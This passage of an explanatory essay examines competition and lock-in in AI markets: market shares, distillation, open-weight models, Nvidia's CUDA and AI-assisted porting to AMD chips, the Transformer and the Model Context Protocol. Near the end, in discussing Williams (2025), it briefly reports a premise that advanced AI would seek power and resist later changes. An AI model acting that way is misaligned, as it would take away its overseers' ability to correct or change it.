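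The OECD found that the number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and that prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%. It also found that the number of developers offering the best available quality at some price rose from 2 to 8 over three years. The growth in the total number of developers is evidence that firms can enter the market, but not that they can win customers. On OpenRouter, most of the new developers released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while the number of developers with closed models stayed at 10 from April to December 2025. Falling prices are also limited evidence of competition, because even a monopolist would usually cut prices somewhat if its costs fell. The rise from 2 to 8 is stronger evidence, because each of those developers offers a model that a careful buyer might choose.

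Buyers still pay a large premium for closed models. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that users paid about six times more for them than for open ones. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were almost 90% cheaper than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. The gap persists on OpenRouter, where changing models takes little effort. Quality differences that benchmarks miss, or greater trust in the large companies, therefore seem more likely explanations there than switching costs.

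### Consumers and businesses in late 2026

Chatbots for the public look more like a market with a lasting leader. The size of the lead depends on the measure. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports estimates that combine website visits with app use, while Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) covers only websites. Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026), a Russian news item, gives user figures from the research firm Sensor Tower. For businesses, Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) uses payments by the American customers of Ramp, an expense-management company.

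| Measure | Leader | Rivals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and app sessions, September 2026 | ChatGPT, over 81% | None at 10% | EconoTimes |
| Web visits, October 2026 | ChatGPT, 56.6% | Gemini 24.7%, Claude 11.7% | Momentic |
| Users, mid-2026 | ChatGPT, 46.4% | Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3% | Monavista Daily |
| Ramp businesses paying, October 2026 | Anthropic, 44.8% | OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% | Kharazian |

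The headline of Hale (2026), *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, is based on the user figures. ChatGPT had 1.1 billion users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million, and the percentages match each app's users divided by the total for all apps. Someone who uses two apps therefore counts twice, and ChatGPT's share can fall when its users add Gemini without leaving, so the headline doesn't mean that most people have gone elsewhere. The session figures suggest that people still open ChatGPT much more often than any other app.

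ChatGPT's lead on the web shrank. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts its share of traffic at about 76% in mid-2025 and 53% a year later. Momentic's October figure, also from Similarweb data, suggests a small recovery since then. Habit, stored history or a preference for the product could each explain why ChatGPT is still ahead, but market shares don't show which of these explanations is right.

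OpenAI lost an early lead among businesses within a year. In April 2025, it had nearly four times as many of Ramp's customers as Anthropic. Anthropic then quadrupled its share while OpenAI's hardly grew, according to VentureBeat (2026). Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Anthropic had 34.4% of Ramp's customers and OpenAI had 32.3%. OpenAI's popularity with the public did not prevent this. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that in a February survey, 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT and only 6% said they used Claude.

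Businesses also buy from competing suppliers at the same time, which Arthur's adopters could not do. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI. Since 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, at least 28.6% must have paid both, or about half of those paying for AI. In a February letter, Kharazian (2026) had put the overlap at 16%, up from 8% a year earlier. A firm with both subscriptions can move work from one to the other without much trouble. Ramp's figures are for customer numbers, however, and 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two companies' revenue. If those few large buyers moved, the revenue loop could quickly turn against a leader.

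### How a lead spreads to rivals

Competitors can learn from a leader without winning its customers. One method is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. The leader has paid for the research, but competitors can train on any answer it sells. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that open models such as Alpaca already relied on the outputs of closed ones. In Arthur's terms, technology B then also receives part of what technology A gains from its users, so A's lead in adoptions gives it less of an advantage.

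Open-weight models spread the gains further. Any company with enough chips can run one, and in late 2025, 14 of these models were each available from at least ten companies on OpenRouter. A company that raises its price much will lose customers to others selling the same model. So even the company with the best model has to justify charging more than the price of a cheap open-weight model that is nearly as good.

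So far these models have held down prices more than they have replaced the leaders. Their share of use on OpenRouter rose from about 25% to 45% between January and August 2025, then fell back to 25% by December. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that only 5.8% of businesses that spend on AI used platforms for running open and Chinese models in June 2026. Of those businesses, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Platform use is an imperfect measure of adoption because a company can run an open model on its own machines.

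Published research and staff who change jobs also carry knowledge between firms. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI was the first to build a successful business on it. Vipra and Korinek observed that leading developers had since become more secretive. Secrecy also limits distillation, which works only on models whose outputs a rival can obtain. If a company keeps its best model for its own research, competitors cannot copy its answers or use it to speed up their own work. Of the five loops, the research loop is therefore the least affected by these counterforces. It is also the one whose effect on a firm's lead nobody has yet measured.

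### The safety dilemma

Vipra and Korinek saw risks to safety whether or not the market tips. While firms compete to win it, each has a reason to release models quickly and spend less on safety research. The value of winning the whole market strengthens that incentive. In the worked example of Arthur's model, moving from a level start to a lead of 2 raises a technology's chance of taking the whole market from 5/8 to 7/8. A firm that expected such odds would pay up to a quarter of the market's value for that small lead, and it might also be willing to skip a few months of testing. A firm that believes the market will tip has this incentive even if the market never does.

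A dominant firm would have less reason to hurry and more reason to prevent accidents, because it would bear more of the losses itself. But if much of the economy depends on one model, a single flaw can cause failures in many places at once. The firm might also gain enough influence to weaken the rules meant to restrain it. Open-weight models reduce the dependence on one supplier, though they also give malicious users a capable model that its developer can no longer withdraw.

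Vipra and Korinek proposed dealing with the two dangers separately. Competition authorities would keep the market open to challengers, for example by acting against predatory pricing. Regulators would set safety standards for the most capable models, much as they do for public utilities. If those standards applied to all the leading competitors, they would also limit how much a firm could gain by cutting corners on safety.

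## How hard would it be to replace AI's chips, model designs and standards?

AI companies replace their models every few months, but they keep the same kinds of chips, basic model design and ways of connecting to other software for much longer. Other people build on these technologies, and that work is hard to carry over to a replacement.

### Chips and CUDA

Developers train and run most large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, the largest maker, has spent two decades building CUDA, a software platform for programming its GPUs. CUDA includes ready-made code for common tasks, tools for finding errors and software that lets thousands of chips train one model together.

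Nvidia's CUDA software produced a network effect. Programmers learned it and used it to write AI libraries, which made Nvidia's chips more useful to the next buyer. More buyers gave more programmers a reason to learn CUDA. Existing users also face switching costs. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it*, companies have built millions of lines of their own code on CUDA. iFeng's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, says internal Amazon documents described CUDA as a major obstacle to the spread of Amazon's own AI chips. Amazon has a huge cloud business and can price its chips as it likes, so this is good evidence that software held customers back.

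Much of the difficulty lies in *kernels*, small programs that carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, as fast as a particular chip allows. Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford group, found that most modern kernels rely on features specific to Nvidia's hardware. Chips from AMD, a rival GPU maker, lack several of these features and have less shared memory. But the group found that the building blocks of kernels, which work on small tiles of a matrix, carry over to AMD's chips, so programmers have to redo the details but don't have to rethink the whole approach.

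Nvidia's lead in software has sometimes grown even while AMD's software improved. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that AMD's library for communication between chips had made decent progress but was falling further behind Nvidia's. Increasing returns to adoption would explain this, but so would Nvidia's larger budget. SemiAnalysis also thought AMD's chips could not yet compete with Nvidia's largest systems, so some buyers may have chosen Nvidia for its hardware.

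The OECD puts Nvidia's share of the GPU market at 90% in 2023. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, cite estimates that GPUs bring in about 80% of the revenue from all AI chips, and that Nvidia will hold 70–75% of this wider market through the decade. Nvidia could match that projection without losing any of its share of GPUs, since 90% of 80% is 72%. In the wider market, it also competes with chips that cloud companies design themselves, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

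### Can AI move software between chips?

In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that its model Claude Mythos Preview had greatly reduced the work of changing chips. According to Downing's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (2026), the company said that bringing one model's prompt processing to AMD's MI355X chip took about three days instead of up to 12 months. Mythos Preview wrote almost all the kernels. Sina's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) traces the statement to presentations for Anthropic's stock market listing and says the software reached a usable level of performance. Its headline puts the time saved at half a year.

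This still falls short of replacing CUDA. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, then generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Patel and Singh explain that prompt processing depends mainly on a chip's computing speed, while generating the reply depends on how fast the chip can read from memory. Software that processes prompts well may generate replies badly. Anthropic's figure covers only prompt processing. It also doesn't cover training, which needs many chips to work together.

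The 12-month baseline may also exaggerate the improvement. Modular (2025), which sells software meant to run on several makes of chip, got its system working on the same AMD chip family in 14 days, because 99.9% of its code did not depend on the chip. Some of the usual delay therefore comes from how companies write their software. Anthropic also had reasons to present the result favourably. It was selling shares and coding models, and AMD had agreed in July to invest up to $5 billion in it (Constantin, 2026, *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic*).

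Even so, the claim is plausible. In July, SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, had used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal software for running its models working on AMD hardware. Jeremy Nixon, founder of the startup Infinity, said his team had used coding agents to rebuild CUDA-like software for another chipmaker in about ten hours. A larger test will come in the first half of 2027, when Anthropic plans to install a first gigawatt of AMD's newer chips, according to AMD's *Becoming a 10x Productivity Engineer*.

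Nvidia had already responded to this kind of argument in August. Ankit Patel, its vice president for developers, told Business Insider that developers were using CUDA's libraries more and more, and that Nvidia also used coding agents to build CUDA faster and test it more widely. The race between AMD and Nvidia can be close. By AMD's own account, its chips took the lead in running a new model, MiniMax-M3, within days of its 2026 release, but Nvidia caught up fast.

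If agents speed up Nvidia and a rival equally, Nvidia may keep its lead in quality, but its customers will still find it easier to leave. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on Nvidia chips and could get the same work from the rival's chips for $900 million. If moving its software takes 12 months, the company misses out on $100 million in savings. If the move takes three days, it misses out on less than $1 million. But if poorly tuned software makes the rival's chips do 10% less work, the company has to buy more of them, which eliminates the saving.

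Sceptics see testing and tuning as a bigger obstacle than writing code. Bing Xu, who sold his last chip-software startup to Nvidia, calls verification "the biggest bottleneck" and thinks CUDA has the best tools for it. Modular's Chris Lattner considers the excitement about AI agents "very overblown", partly because agents have few public examples of chip software to learn from.

AI seems to be lowering the cost of moving existing code. There is less evidence that it has made CUDA's well-tested libraries less attractive to new users. Large buyers were already dividing their orders among suppliers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, describes about $800 billion in contracts for TPUs and GPUs, and The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* reports that Anthropic is also using its models to help design its own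 chips. A company that size could afford to adapt its software several times even at the old cost. Cheaper porting would make more difference to small firms that now choose Nvidia by default, if they can get other chips. Patel and Singh cite a forecast that the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, will last until at least the end of 2027.

### The Transformer and the hardware lottery

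Chips also influence which model designs researchers pursue. In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, called this the "hardware lottery". A research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example was deep neural networks. Researchers had worked out their key methods by the end of the 1980s, but the computers of the time ran them too slowly. The networks took off around 2012, once researchers were using GPUs, which chipmakers had developed for video games.

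The Transformer suited GPUs from the start. The recurrent networks it replaced read a text one word at a time, which left much of a GPU idle. During training, a Transformer processes a whole passage at once, using a mechanism called *attention* to relate each word to others. After it succeeded, programmers tuned their libraries for attention, and startups such as Etched began designing chips specifically for Transformers. A new model design now has to compete with the Transformer on software and chips that people have adapted to it.

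Suppose a rival design needs half as many calculations as a Transformer, but today's chips perform those calculations at a quarter of the speed. Training the rival then takes twice as long as training the Transformer. On a chip made for the rival, training might take half as long as the Transformer's does, but investors have little reason to fund a chip for a design that looks slow.

Developers have changed the Transformer a great deal, and it has lasted partly because they could replace its parts. In the original design, each attention unit stores its own data about every earlier token when the model generates text. By Patel and Singh's figures, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, would need 68.7 gigabytes to store this data for 128,000 tokens, about five times the space its parameters take up. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 shares the data among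 groups of attention units and needs 17.2 gigabytes. Patel and Singh attribute such changes to the limits of memory hardware, which supports Hooker's view that chips shape model design.

Changing how a model's attention works or how its layers connect takes extra work, but it can be done. DeepSeek changed both in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model released in April 2026 that mixes three kinds of attention and uses a more complex kind of connection between its layers. AMD found that Megatron-LM, a widely used training library, relied on assumptions that don't hold for this design.

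Other developers have replaced most of the attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (2026) uses standard attention in only one layer out of four. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine a few attention layers with Mamba layers, which condense earlier text into a fixed-size summary. The Chinese company MiniMax also tried a hybrid, but returned to full attention for its M2 model in 2025. It said that the hybrid had done worse at multi-step reasoning and that the software for alternatives was less mature. The immature software is evidence for the hardware lottery, but the weaker reasoning suggests that full attention also had advantages of its own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how far those models have moved from the original Transformer.

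Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that GPUs made the Transformer the easiest design to pursue, and that researchers mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. Seol would combine modules with different structures for vision, hearing and memory, as the brain does. But the Transformer's dominance doesn't show that it kept out a better design. Running well on hardware that people can buy is an advantage, as it was for QWERTY on early typewriters. Seol would need to show that a specific alternative achieves more on the same budget, including the cost of any new chips and software. Few companies will pay for a large trial of an unproven design, so the lack of a proven rival is only weak evidence in the Transformer's favour. Coding agents could make trials cheaper by writing kernels for unusual designs.

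### A standard shared by rivals

Before a model can search a company's files or book a meeting, someone has to connect it to the software that does those things. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these connections. A toolmaker writes one program, called a server, that describes what the tool can do, and any AI application that supports MCP can then use the tool. Connecting ten applications to a hundred tools would take a thousand connectors if each pair needed its own. With MCP it takes 110 pieces of software, one for each application and each tool.

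Every new server makes MCP more useful to applications, and every new application gives toolmakers another reason to write a server. OpenAI announced its support in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft adopted MCP that spring. By December, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public servers. That month it gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had just founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block as part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The new foundation oversees funding, while MCP's maintainers decide on technical changes.

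Anthropic's rivals adopted its Model Context Protocol (MCP) when they could have promoted their own, which is good evidence that the market tipped. It is less clear that MCP would be hard to replace. Its first version had no standard way for a server to check who was calling it, and the maintainers added one within months. Agents that write code can also use a tool's programming interface without MCP, and might be able to write converters for a better protocol.

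A locked-in standard can make it easier to change suppliers. A company that has linked 20 internal tools to OpenAI's models through connectors that work only with those models must rebuild all 20 connectors before it can move to Claude. If it used MCP, it can keep the connectors, though it might still lose stored history and instructions tuned for one model. But the OECD warns that common standards can also strengthen first movers by helping them build ecosystems and exclusive bundles. A large developer could add features to MCP that work only with its own models. Shared governance makes it harder to put such features into the official standard, but it cannot prevent a company from adding them to its own products.

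### Costly, unlikely or permanent?

Lock-in is often a reason to worry about AI's future, but people use the word for claims of very different strength:

| Claim | What its supporters need to show |
|---|---|
| An early choice is costly to reverse | Changing it later costs much more than choosing differently at the start |
| The market is unlikely to reverse it | Companies and users would not gain enough individually to make the change |
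| It is permanent | No new technology, law or joint decision could reverse it |

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that early decisions about training data, safety rules or whether to publish a model's parameters leave "foundational imprints" on later systems, though Jedlička also expects AI's development to branch and sometimes reverse. Supporting this claim would require following a particular choice through several generations of models and showing that it became more expensive to reverse. Some imprints look fairly cheap to remove. In February 2025, for example, the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. In Jedlička's historical example, American railways also reversed early choices, eventually replacing more than twenty incompatible track gauges with one.

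In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) expects new path dependencies as AI takes over the writing of software, because control over the means of producing software becomes more important. This too is mainly a claim about cost, and it would need evidence that companies find it harder to change AI suppliers or maintain their programs as they rely more on AI. The AMD work suggests the opposite, because AI made old software easier to move in that case.

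The second claim fits the argument of *The AI Regime* (Moggi, 2026) that AI is concentrated in a few firms because the industry improves models by using more computing power and data. If so, ordinary competition would not end that concentration, however often those firms overtook one another. Moggi would need to show that bigger models keep bringing large enough gains to beat cheaper approaches, and that no challenger could profit from a different method. To call the outcome a market failure, Moggi would also need to show that changing it would be worth the cost, as the test of remediability requires.

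Williams (2025) makes the strongest claim, arguing in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution* that AI will be set on an irreversible path towards either competition or cooperation, depending on which of two forms of intelligence comes first. One is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. The other is "decentralized collective intelligence", in which many people and systems solve problems together.

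Williams cites Arthur and David, but their theories do not support permanent lock-in. In Arthur's model, a large enough subsidy can reverse lock-in, and David allowed for outside shocks. Williams also proposes testing the claim with simulations and studies of past lock-ins. A simulation could show that permanence follows from certain assumptions, but Williams would still have to show that those assumptions hold. Many past lock-ins ended, so they are poor evidence that this one could not. The most promising part of the argument is its other premise, that advanced AI would seek power and resist later changes. If it did, its power to block change would explain why the path lasted, even without increasing returns to adoption.

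### Keeping choices open

Interoperability, the ability of different products to work together, makes it easier to change one part of a system. In AI, this includes common ways to connect to tools, software that runs on several makes of chip, and ways for customers to take their data with them. It helps most when companies arrange it before they build too much on one supplier's product.

Large buyers can also keep a second supplier in business. In the early 1980s IBM wanted more than one source of processors for its personal computer, so Intel licensed its designs to AMD. AI companies and governments could reserve part of their spending for rival chips, though they would then have to maintain more software. Public research funders could pay for fair trials of model designs that do not suit today's GPUs. These trials would be useful even if the Transformer won, because developers would then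 know how much they were giving up by keeping it.

The OECD advises governments to monitor AI markets as they develop, promote interoperability, and examine acquisitions and partnerships that might lock in users. It also recognises that early action may hamper innovation, but that if governments wait, concentration may become too entrenched for remedies to work well. Subsidies pose the same dilemma in Arthur's model, where they cost more after lock-in. Governments can avoid picking a winner early by keeping several options available. But an interoperability rule that requires a particular technical standard too early may lock in a poor one. Governments can reduce that risk by requiring companies to let customers move their data and tools to a competitor, while leaving engineers free to change how the transfer works.
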